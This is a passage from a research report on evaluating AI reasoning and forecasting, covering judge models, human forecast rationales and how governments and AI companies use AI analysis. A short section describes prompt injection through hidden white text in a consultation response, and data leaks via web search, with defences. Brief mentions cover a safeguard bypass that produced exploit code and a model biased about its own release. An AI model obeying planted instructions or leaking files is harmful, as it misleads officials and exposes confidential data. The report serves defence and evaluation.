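| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 3.04 | 37.8% |

The gap between the experts and Fable 5 is 33 percentage points on the checklist but only 0.19 on the quality scale. Much of this difference may arise because the people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists. An equally good consultant who hadn't seen the checklist might have missed some of the same points as the models. But the experts' answers ranked above every model's in 74% of direct comparisons, which is better evidence of a real lead.

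The design also lowered the models' solve rates. Question writers had to revise each question or its checklist, about 30 times on average, until a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the checklist, the same threshold later used in deciding whether a model had solved the question. The 56.9% therefore applies to questions selected for being hard for AI, and Fable 5 would probably do better on an ordinary week's work. Nobody checked whether the recommended actions would have worked.

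Keeping such a test up to date takes many hours of grading. Each grader needed about 50 minutes per answer, so adding one model would take nearly 700 hours for the full set. Arnal and colleagues found that 150 questions were more than enough to rank these six models, which would reduce the work to about 250 hours. Using judging that already takes place may reduce the extra work further. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests submitting AI work to law reviews and best-paper competitions, much as the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions.

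### Training a model to judge

If experts are too slow, a team can train a judge model to predict their ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt with LMCA and the open model Qwen 3.6-27B. The judge reads a position and a critique and assigns a probability to each rating from 0 to 9, and its score is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. Training moved the probabilities towards the expert's rating.

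Training improved the judge's performance on critiques it hadn't seen in all five splits of the data. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. One split used only 343 critiques for training. These results are encouraging, although predicting ratings is easier than producing good arguments.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. In one test set, the expert had rated 58 AI-written critiques at 0.1 or below. The original model rated them 0.72 on average and gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It rated equally bad human-written critiques lower, at 0.62 on average. After training, it gave none of the bad critiques 0.9 or more.

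*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI builds such judges. The team asked senior professionals to explain how they assessed particular AI answers, and turned the common steps into written standards. Other experts used these standards to label examples, and engineers adjusted a judge until it reproduced the labels. The company requires a score of at least 0.67 for agreement between experts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It also requires the judge to have an F1 score above 0.70, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of the experts' labels it finds.

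They tested this method on AI answers about the news. Experts had an agreement score of 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, and the judge's F1 score was 0.86. The experts' agreement on the direction of any political lean was 0.65, just below the company's threshold.

The judge was also good at classifying individual sources, with an F1 score of 0.81. But its sourcing scores for whole answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores. An official who wants to know which of two reports has better sources would get much less help from it than they might expect from the F1 score.

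Goldfarb and colleagues also asked coding agents to build judges without expert guidance, and these judges did far worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the agents had to invent their own scale and weren't told what the experts counted as a bad source. A fairer test would give the agents the written standards and leave out only the labelled examples.

### How noisy ratings limit a judge's score

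Suppose an expert and a judge rate five critiques of the same text:

| Critique | Expert | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The judge puts two of the ten pairs (A and B, D and E) in the wrong order. The expert's ratings differ by 0.2 in each pair, so the weighted ranking error is (0.2 + 0.2)/10 = 0.04. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also uses this measure. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.75. According to Epoch AI, an LMCA score is this correlation multiplied by 100, using the average rating where several experts rated a critique. This judge would score 75.

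Some of the disagreement may be the expert's fault. Suppose each expert's rating is the true quality plus independent noise, and two experts' ratings have a correlation of ρ. A judge that always gives the true quality will have a correlation with the average of *k* experts of

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

In EuroExec, two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.29 for quality and 0.52 for the checklist:

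| | Two graders' correlation | Perfect judge against one grader | Perfect judge against the average of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Checklist | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

For a perfect judge to reach 0.85, the team would need about seven graders per answer to rate quality but only three to apply the checklist. A specific checklist can therefore save a lot of grading, as long as it covers what matters.

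The formula also helps explain why a model's rankings can agree better with individual experts than the experts' rankings agree with each other. When Arnal and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, grade the answers, its rank correlation with individual experts was 0.47 to 0.51, compared with 0.34 to 0.43 between experts. They call this an artifact of the model's more extreme scores, but stretching scores apart doesn't change a ranking. A simpler explanation is that the model's grades were less noisy than one person's. That doesn't make them more correct, and they were still biased. The model gave Fable 5 a score of 4.54 for quality where people gave 4.14, and it scored the weakest models lower than people did.

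The calculation assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If the experts share a bias, they will agree with each other, and a judge that learns the bias will score well.

### When developers optimise towards a flawed judge

Forethought uses the term epistemic misalignment for tools that lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing. A tool with no bad aims can do this just because its developers optimised it towards a slightly wrong measure of good reasoning.

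Suppose a judge's score is the sum of an argument's quality and its persuasiveness, which is independent of quality. Across a model's answers, both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point for quality and 2 for persuasiveness. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be about 5.6 points above average, but only about 1.1 of those points will come from quality. If human readers are swayed by persuasiveness as the judge is, they will also report a large improvement.

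Training can have worse effects than this, as Gemma's lower accuracy on fables shows. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found the problem only because they also ran tests with known answers and presented the same dispute from both sides. Nobody has a known answer to check against for a question such as whether digital minds are conscious. Forethought worries that people could hand over the future to digital minds that aren't conscious, or mistreat ones that are.

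Using a second AI to check the judge raises the same question about the second AI, and small errors could grow from one AI to the next. Forethought acknowledges that it doesn't have a solution.

### Testing the safeguards

A team can plant a known error in a good argument and check whether the judge catches it. The two critiques about Aunt Dahlia are a natural example, because they reach the same verdict but only one gives the right reason. The team must decide in advance which scores should change. Under LMCA's rubric, a false side remark lowers correctness but not strength, while breaking a necessary step should lower both. A judge that catches 50 out of 50 planted errors could still miss up to about 6% of similar ones. It may also miss errors too subtle for the team to think of, which are the ones that matter most here.

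The Qwen judge gave paraphrased critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, and its improvement carried over to the paraphrases, so it hadn't simply memorised the wording. But paraphrasing also barely changed the original model's ratings, and that model gave terrible critiques an average of 0.72. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of good judgement. A harder version would rewrite weak arguments in a confident expert style and strong ones in clumsy prose, then check that the strong ones still get higher ratings.

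**Held-out experts.** Forum AI's standards worked for experts who hadn't helped write them. But those experts were following the same instructions, so their agreement shows that the instructions are clear but doesn't show that they are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that an equally qualified panel might have produced different labels. The Qwen study held out critiques but not raters. A team should train on one group's ratings and test on ratings from people with a different background, who write down their reasons before seeing any rubric. For the inspection office, that might mean training on ratings by AI policy researchers and testing on ratings by factory inspectors.

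**Questions whose answers arrive later.** Before an event, the judge can rate the arguments of two forecasters who disagree, and the team can later see who was closer. Good arguments sometimes support wrong forecasts, so this takes many questions. If the forecaster with the higher-rated argument is closer 55% of the time, the team needs about 780 questions to distinguish that reliably from chance. Of the four safeguards, this is the only one that tests the judge against actual events instead of other people's opinions. But a judge that is good at rating arguments about next year's unemployment may be no use for rating arguments about the ethics of digital minds.

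DTBench is a faster check because its answers are already known. Fable 5 got 98% right, so the test can still identify weak judges but can't distinguish between the best ones. A team should use all four safeguards and keep some of the material private. Forum AI doesn't publish its test questions, and Redwood gives out LMCA only on request.

### Models that reason better than the raters

Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027. They extrapolate from a roughly linear trend since late 2024, and new models could easily improve faster than that trend.

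In mathematics, testers can set problems that nobody has solved because a computer can check the solution, but conceptual questions have no such check. Once a model reasons better than the raters, it will lose points wherever it is right and they are wrong. A model that has learned to imitate their mistakes could score above 85, which is the score a perfect judge would get, so a team should be suspicious of a score well above that.

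The texts, the critiques and any written reasons for the ratings will remain useful after that, because people can rate the arguments again. A trained judge will probably be out of date much sooner, since Opus 4.8 beat the trained Qwen judge with only a prompt.

The team can also study disagreements between a model and its raters to find out whether the model has become the better judge. When their ratings differ widely, the raters reread the text without seeing the model's view, then read its reasons and decide whether to change their rating. If they change it in most cases, the model may be the better judge, or it may just be persuasive. To find out which, the team can have the model argue for its real rating in half of the cases and for a rating it considers wrong in the other half. If the raters change their ratings equally often in both halves, they can no longer tell the model's good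 arguments from its bad ones, and their ratings are no longer a safe test of that model.

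## Collecting human forecast rationales and reasoning records

Raters' written reasons can help show whether a model has become better than they are. Over the years, forecasting tournaments have produced hundreds of thousands of rationales, but most are too short to show how the forecaster arrived at a number.

### What exists

One of the largest collections comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) count 424,764 rationales on 498 questions. They analysed 55,463 of them, taking each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question if it had at least ten words. These rationales had a median length of 35 words and total about 3.3 million words. IARPA (2017) announced the release of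 millions of the project's forecasts but did not mention the rationales, so a team that wants the text should first check whether the public files include it.

These rationales rarely contain the reasoning a developer would most like a model to learn. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o look for 60 patterns of reasoning, and it found causal reasoning in 77% of rationales and statistical reasoning in 19%. Fewer than 1% broke the problem into parts, assessed how reliable a source was, or tested how much the forecast depended on an assumption. Lack of time is one likely reason. According to *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, nearly all tournaments have at least 30 questions, because organisers need that many to identify the best forecasters. Spending ten hours on each question would take at least 300 hours.

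ForecastBench's 2024 survey has more detail. Its 39 superforecasters listed their search terms and the web pages they found useful, and they forecast alone before seeing each other's reasoning. All participants agreed that the organisers could publish their answers and use them to train AI, and the data have a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 4.0). But about eight superforecasters answered each of the 200 questions, so they produced only about 1,600 sets of answers. The 500 members of the public had an hour to answer 20 questions, or three minutes per question. When Karger and colleagues published their paper, they were still removing personal details from the individual texts.

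Public forecasting sites have much more text, but its quality is uneven. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) used 55,099 forecasts with written reasons by 2,284 people on Good Judgment Open, after removing those whose reasons were mostly quotations. Metaculus (2022) had collected over a million predictions on more than 6,000 questions by September 2022. One of its questions about the arrival of general AI has 617 comments, while some others have none.

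Metaculus's terms prohibit redistribution, so Karger and colleagues had to get permission even to republish its questions. niplav, who maintains a library of about 4.2 million forecasts from several platforms, says researchers can ask Metaculus for private data. *Raw Dataset from "Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models"*, by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, offers data from Metaculus and four other platforms under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A team that wants to republish comments should still check each platform's terms. Posts on the Effective Altruism Forum are simpler to reuse, because Effective Ventures' *Terms of Use* put them under an irrevocable licence that requires only credit to the author.

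Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament argued about dangers that may not resolve for decades, which makes their discussions unusually relevant to strategy. Outsiders can read these arguments mainly through the organisers' reports. Participants also had an incentive to persuade each other, so they may have left out some of their doubts.

Government programmes seldom release their analysts' reasoning. The dataset *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* covers 1,514 forecasts from intelligence memoranda produced by a secretariat in Canada's Privy Council Office. It lists probabilities, outcomes, difficulty and the analysts' experience, but not their arguments.

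### Prompts, graders and a baseline

The easiest way to use a good rationale is to put it in a prompt as an example. In a 2019 tournament, forecasters predicted whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One wrote that Kim Jong Un goes to great lengths to get attention when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) found in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* that top forecasters made more comparisons with past cases, as the second forecaster did.

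That lesson may not help a current model. FutureSearch found that its AI agents rely on past frequencies too readily, without checking whether their causes are still present. Examples that correct a common human mistake could therefore make this tendency worse.

There is little evidence that human advice in prompts helps much. Karger and colleagues combined forecasts from three models using three prompts written by superforecasters, and the combination did not reach the top ten on either of their initial leaderboards. The comparison is rough because most of the top ten entries had access to market prices. The prompt experiments in *AI forecasting in 2026* suggest that the choice of model matters more than the prompt.

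Rationales have been more useful for building graders. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o score each pattern 0, 1 or 2, then fitted a formula that turned the scores into a prediction of accuracy. These are the correlations with actual accuracy:

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's pattern scores | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis software | 0.06 | 0.39 |

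A correlation of 0.19 explains less than 4% of the variation, but a single outcome is mostly noise. In a separate comparison, the pattern scores predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the forecaster's record from the previous season (0.16 against 0.13). Accuracy differed mostly between the worst-scoring rationales and the rest, so the grader is better at flagging weak reasoning than at finding the best.

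On the same tournament's data, forecasters' ratings of 5,190 rationales correlated less with accuracy than the pattern scores did (0.07 against 0.23). The ratings correlated much more with a measure of length (0.62), which was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a newer study, whose questions resolved in 2025, people's ratings correlated slightly more than the pattern scores with the accuracy of single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), but less with the accuracy of forecasters (0.33 against 0.46).

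Grading all 55,463 rationales cost about $400, so a team can repeat it with each new model. The formula may not work on AI-written rationales, though, because they can easily include base rates and counterarguments that had no effect on the forecast.

Graders can also improve a crowd's forecast. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021) reports that software combined people's forecasts better when it also read their reasons, during the first three quarters of the time a question was open.

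Old rationales are also a baseline for how people reasoned before AI help was common. The Good Judgment rationales were written at least seven years before ChatGPT. If forecasters today used statistics in 40% of their rationales, up from 19% then, AI assistants might be part of the reason. The comparison would need similar questions and instructions, because Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues found that training and teamwork also changed how people wrote.

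### Whether training needs human reasoning

Forecasting models have improved a great deal without learning from human rationales. Chandak and colleagues trained OpenForecaster on the OpenForesight questions by rewarding correct answers and well-judged probabilities. They chose this method partly because detailed, correct reasoning about the future is hard to get from people. Turtel and colleagues' model also improved after training on outcomes. Halawi and colleagues trained a model on reasoning written by models, selecting examples that had led to better forecasts than the market's.

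These results suggest that human rationales are unnecessary for training on questions with outcomes. The studies weren't designed to test whether adding some would help, but a model that learned to imitate 35-word rationales might well get worse. A team with a training budget for ordinary forecasting should spend it on well-filtered questions.

The case for collecting human reasoning is stronger in fields such as strategy and ethics, where models can't be rewarded based on outcomes. Forethought argues that these fields may need more examples written by hand, because right answers are hard to generate and existing training data contain little excellent strategic thinking.

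Forethought thinks training would probably need dozens of times more ratings than the 2,140 in LMCA, the dataset of rated arguments. Thirty times as many would be about 64,000, and at ten minutes each they would take

$$\frac{64{,}200 \times 10}{60} = 10{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

That is about six people working full-time for a year, or roughly $1.1 million at $100 an hour. Forethought gives no calculation for its estimate. The Qwen judge improved after training on as few as 343 critiques, though training a model to produce good arguments may take far more data than training one to grade them. A team should collect a few hundred records and test whether they help before paying for tens of thousands.

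### How to collect a record

1. **Choose a few questions.** Five experts who spend three hours on each of 20 questions need 300 hours in total. Most of the questions should be ones that outcomes can't settle soon, but a few should resolve within a year, to give some idea of whose judgement to trust.
2. **Get consent first.** Ask separately about storage, publication and AI training. Explain that the team can delete a record later but can't easily remove it from a model that has already learned from it.
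3. **Lock the first answer.** Each expert records a forecast and reasons before seeing anyone else's, or a model's.
4. **Ask about the steps.** The expert lists sources, rejected options and confidence in each step.
5. **Log every update.** Add the new forecast, the time and the reason without overwriting the old entry.
6. **Keep some records unpublished.** Set aside about a fifth of the questions at random, with every record on them, so that published records don't give away the test.

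Here is a complete record for an invented bill:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Will parliament pass the bill creating an inspection office for AI companies by 30 June 2027? |
| Forecaster | Number 14, a former parliamentary clerk |
| First forecast | 58%, alone, 11 January 2027, 10:40 |
| Reasons | 14 of 20 similar bills passed within six months (70%). Minus 12 points because a coalition partner opposes unannounced inspections |
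| Sources | Parliament's database of bills and the partner's press release of 8 January, with saved copies |
| Rejected options | Comparing with all government bills (91% passed), because most are routine. Treating the partner's opposition as fatal, because other parties could supply the votes |
| Confidence in each step | 75% that the 20 bills are a fair comparison, 50% that the partner will vote against |
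| What would change the forecast | No committee report by the end of March |
| Update | 66%, 14 January, 15:05. In discussion, a colleague pointed out that the partner had voted for a similar clause in 2025 |
| AI use | A model found the database. The forecaster wrote the text and saw no AI forecast |
| Time spent | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| Consent | Storage, anonymous publication and AI training |
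| Use | Unpublished test set |
| Outcome and later comments | Blank until July, then stored separately |

If the bill fails, the record will help show whether the comparison was poor or the forecaster misjudged the partner. For a question with no outcome, the expert gives a provisional answer instead of a forecast and fills in the other fields the same way.

### How records mislead

People are often wrong about how they reached a judgement. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues criticise an earlier study for relying on forecasters who ticked boxes afterwards to show which methods they had used. Locking the first answer prevents people from rewriting their reasons once they know the outcome, but the reasons they first gave may still not be the real ones. An interviewer can test a stated reason, such as the coalition partner's opposition to the bill, by asking what the forecast would be if the partner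 supported it. If the answer is still 58%, the opposition probably had little effect on the forecast.

AI-drafted text is a growing problem because it spoils a record as a human baseline and an example of human reasoning. The documentation for ForecastBench's data mentions a field called "suspected_LLM", so its designers evidently expected some. A team can ask people to declare any AI help, and shouldn't cut their pay for admitting it. It can also ask some experts to explain their reasoning aloud in live interviews, where it is harder to use a chatbot unnoticed.

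Written records over-represent people who like writing. In the Good Judgment data, people who wrote at least ten qualifying rationales in a season were more accurate than those who wrote at least one, who were slightly more accurate than average. But the most accurate forecasters don't always write the best rationales. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* features one person who had the top accuracy score in a tournament and another who wrote the best rationale in the tournament's last month. A team should find accurate forecasters who write little and interview them.

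Officials may be unable to share the evidence behind their most important judgements. They can write a public version of their reasoning on the day they make a judgement, leaving out secret sources and marking each omission. If they wait until the documents are declassified, they will have to reconstruct their reasons from memory. A ministry can also keep full records on its own computers and test models on them there.

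Finally, experts may reason differently when they know that someone will read their reasons. In one experimental condition in IARPA's tournaments, forecasters expected to be judged on how well their rationales followed the training guidelines, not on accuracy. Forecasters judged this way have a reason to write what the guidelines recommend, even if they reasoned differently. To check whether recording changes the forecasts, a team can randomly choose half of each expert's questions for full records, take only a probability on the rest, and compare the scores. With 100 forecasts, this comparison will detect only a large effect.

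### How long the records stay useful

Records of human reasoning are a good candidate for early collection, especially first answers given before any AI advice, because nobody can collect them later. By 2028, an expert who made a forecast in 2026 will know what happened and will probably have spent two more years working with AI.

Human rationales and reasoning records will become less useful as instruction as models overtake the people who wrote them. This may already have happened in ordinary forecasting, where the best AI systems are about level with top humans. FutureSearch has also released AI-written research summaries and rationales that are detailed enough to trace where the reasoning went wrong, which few 35-word human rationales allow. Expert reasoning about strategy and ethics may stay useful for longer, but Cooper and colleagues' rough estimate that models will reach LMCA's ceiling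 around August 2027 suggests that a team should test its first few hundred records on current models as soon as it has them, rather than take years to assemble a training set.

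## Connecting AI analysis to decisions in governments and AI companies

Even a good forecast doesn't help a minister if it arrives after the decision. Delivering it in time requires secure access to the ministry's files and someone whose job is to check the forecast. Arranging these can take longer than building the AI forecasting system.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a minister has to decide by 29 January 2027 whether to drop unannounced inspections from the bill creating an inspection office for AI companies. A coalition partner opposes them. In a working system, an invented request might go like this:

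1. **Request.** An official writes down the decision, the options, who will decide and by when. The question is how likely parliament is to pass the bill by 30 June if the minister drops the inspections, and how likely if the minister keeps them.
2. **Search.** Software searches parliament's database and the ministry's files with the official's own access rights. It finds notes of a meeting with the partner, but leaves out legal advice that this official isn't allowed to open.
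3. **Model call.** The software sends the question, the date and the passages to a model. It asks for a probability for each option, with reasons and the passage behind each factual claim.
4. **Review.** The model answers 78% without the inspections and 62% with them. An analyst opens the cited passages, finds that the model has counted a failed bill as a success, and lowers the figures to 74% and 58%.
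5. **Delivery.** The minister gets one page in the ministry's usual briefing format on 27 January. It has both probabilities, the main reasons and what would change them.
6. **Log.** The system stores the model's forecasts, the analyst's changes and the minister's choice. If the minister drops the inspections and the bill passes, the analyst's forecast scores 0.068 and the model's 0.048 (lower is better). Nobody can score the forecasts for the option the minister rejected.

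One result like this is no reason to stop reviewing, but after a few hundred the log would show whether analysts' changes help.

### Connectors, permissions and hosting

A connector is software that lets the system query one source, such as a database, and returns the results in a standard form. Finding out what data an organisation has and who controls them is often harder than building the connector. In January 2026, the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), gave its branches 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data at all levels of classification and how to access them. Officials who refuse a request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). A ministry could adopt the same rule on refusals at almost no cost.

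The software should check that the official has permission to read a passage before giving it to the model, because a model that has read a secret document may reveal it even when told not to. The finished briefing and the log both need the strictest limits that apply to any document behind the briefing. Permissions also affect scoring, because two officials who ask the same question may get different forecasts if they can open different files. The log should therefore list the documents each search could access.

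The model needs a secure place to run. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three models have been cleared for the defence department's Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. The department also plans to put the newest models on its secret and top-secret networks. These networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so a forecaster there can't search the web. The team has to copy in a news archive regularly, which it can also use for backtesting.

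A provenance record shows where each statement came from. For every passage, the system stores the document's version, the time of retrieval and a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the text. The reviewer still has to read the passage, because models often cite pages that don't support their claims, as Onweller and colleagues found. The Department of War was therefore too optimistic when it said, at the launch of its AI portal, that connecting Gemini to Google Search would make its outputs reliable.

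### An interface that lets models change

A gateway is a layer of software between the models and the rest of the system. It converts each request into the supplier's format and each reply into a standard record with a probability, reasons and passage numbers. The team can then change models by editing one setting and running its technical tests, without changing the connectors or the log. The defence department's January strategy similarly requires designs that "enable component replacement at commercial velocity", according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026).

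Offering several models is only part of making it possible to switch between them. Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says the three models on the department's portal give users a "first, second and third opinion". But staff had already deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents there by June 2026, according to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2026). Gemini was the only model on the portal at that time. If those agents exist only in one supplier's format, staff will have to rebuild them to use another model. The office was also moving the data behind its policy search tool, GAMECHANGER, into the portal, starting with a Gemini product. A team that wants to be able to switch models should keep its prompts, documents and logs outside any supplier's product.

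### Untrusted text in retrieved documents

Connectors also bring in text that outsiders wrote. In an attack called prompt injection, a lobby group could add a line in white letters on a white background to its response to a public consultation, telling any AI that reads it to report that the bill will fail. The model receives this line in the same stream of text as its real instructions, and may follow it.

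The risk is greater when the model has also read internal files. A hidden instruction could make it put confidential text into a web search, where an outsider might see it. The system should block outside searches once a restricted passage has entered the conversation. The model that reads outside documents also shouldn't be able to send messages or change files.

The software can check whether one document has too much influence by repeating the forecast with each document removed in turn. With 20 documents, this takes 20 extra model calls. If removing one consultation response moves the forecast from 50% to 74%, and the response contains no important facts, the reviewer should inspect its raw text. This check won't catch a false claim planted in many documents.

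### What intelligence standards require

US intelligence agencies have written rules for analysis, and an AI-written product has to meet them too. They are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. An analyst who expresses a likelihood in words must use one of these terms:

| Probability | Permitted terms |
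|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely, probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain, nearly certain |

Software can apply the table automatically once the team decides how to handle forecasts that fall in two ranges, such as exactly 80%, or in none, such as 0.5%.

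A briefing should give the number beside the word, because words like "likely" lose information that a decision may depend on. In the inspection example, 74% and 58% both count as "likely", so a minister who saw only the words would think that dropping the inspections made no difference. If a reader takes "likely" to mean the middle of its range, 67.5%, the score of a calibrated forecast of *p* gets worse by (*p* − 0.675)² on average. Over the whole range this loss averages 0.25²/12, or about 0.005, which is more than half of the 0.009 improvement from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

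The directive separates how likely an event is from how confident the analyst is in the basis for that judgement. Products must not state both a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst could write, "Parliament is likely to pass the bill by 30 June. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on notes of one meeting." Code can flag sentences that break this rule.

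Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternative explanations, and name signs that would change their view. A companion directive, ICD 206, sets detailed rules for sourcing. Most of these requirements can go into a prompt and a reviewer's checklist as they are.

A product has to explain how new information or different reasoning changed an earlier judgement, which is harder when models change often. If last month's model gave 58% and this month's gives 66%, the change might come from new evidence or just from the new model. The team can find out by running the old model on the new evidence. If it still gives 58%, the change came from the new model, and the team should tell readers this in the briefing.

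Every agency must also review its products against these standards, which include accuracy. A log of exact probabilities and outcomes would make accuracy much easier to review.

### What governments have deployed

At the start of 2025, only about 80,000 people in the defence department had used generative AI. The department's portal, GenAI.mil, opened that December. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

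Published figures for the number of GenAI.mil users don't agree. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day after Harper's article, gives a weekly figure higher than Harper's total, so the two officials must have been counting different things or one of them was wrong. The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports 1.5 million daily users after six months. That is probably the total number of users, because *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) gives the same number without the word "daily".

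None of these figures measures accuracy or influence on decisions. People use the portal for paperwork such as job descriptions and reports to Congress. The Department of War describes its version of ChatGPT as a tool for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning and policy. Officials from OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). The portal may save a great deal of time, but these uses give little evidence about the quality of AI advice on hard decisions.

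US intelligence agencies have moved from using AI to summarise material towards using it to write finished reports. In 2024, the CIA's OSIRIS system used a language model to summarise public material and answer specialists' questions, but it did not write analytic products, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the agency had used AI to create an intelligence report without human involvement. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, expected AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He also said that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The CIA has therefore shown that it can produce a report this way, which is much easier than producing one that improves a decision.

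Some people in government doubt that AI can do the core of an analyst's job. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI can't think, and adds that a language model will describe itself as unable to generate new knowledge. Such self-descriptions are weak evidence, and AI agents have since solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The paper is more useful on what analysts do, which includes weighing rival interpretations, bringing out dissent and building consensus. Agreement among models can't replace agreement among the people who have to carry out a decision.

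The British government's Incubator for AI builds tools for civil servants, such as Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes. This is also mainly a way to produce reports faster. Forecasting programmes such as Cosmic Bazaar, the British government's internal forecasting platform, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative ask precise questions and score the answers. A ministry with access to such a platform could enter its AI forecaster alongside the human forecasters. It would still have to record separately whether anyone used the forecasts, because people may ignore even accurate ones.

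### Reports nobody reads

AI makes reports easier to write but doesn't give anyone more time to read them. An adviser who has five hours a week for reading and takes 20 minutes per report can read 15. If the office uses AI to produce 60 reports a week instead of 15, three-quarters of them will go unread, and the adviser may miss the most important one.

The simplest remedy is to write a report only when somebody has named a decision, a reader and a deadline. The office should also measure whether briefings influence decisions, by having the decision-maker write down a provisional choice before reading, which takes a minute, and the final choice afterwards. If the choice changes in 4 of 40 cases, the briefings are probably having some effect, but if it never changes, they may only be confirming what people already believed. A changed choice can still be a mistake, so the office has to consider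 this measure together with the accuracy scores.

### Risk decisions inside AI companies

AI companies also make high-stakes decisions with deadlines, especially about whether to release a model. In June 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether a newly discovered way around the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5 gave attackers anything new. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

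The company could make this comparison quickly because older models were still available. The result is good evidence that this particular code was not much of a secret, although Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. The government saw the matter as more serious. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable.

The two sides had no agreed scale for such findings. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a technique for bypassing safeguards by:

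- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

Experts could score past cases on this scale now, so that a company could test whether a new model gives similar scores before relying on it in an emergency.

Besides testing models, companies could use them as advisers in launch reviews. OpenAI could do this at two points, because the rules it described in November 2026 require a review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and another before release. The earlier review matters because a model can do harm before any customer uses it. Employees may give it access to source code, confidential documents and the systems that train the next model.

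A company could attach forecasting questions to each review. Before staff use, it might ask whether monitors will find the model breaking its access limits within 60 days. Before a release, it might ask whether outside testers will find a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour within 90 days, or whether a government will restrict the model within 30 days. A government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. The reviewers should also get these forecasts from an older model or another company's model, because the model under review may be biased about its own release.

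### Losing a supplier

Anthropic released Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Anthropic later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the models were unavailable within hours, and that the United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

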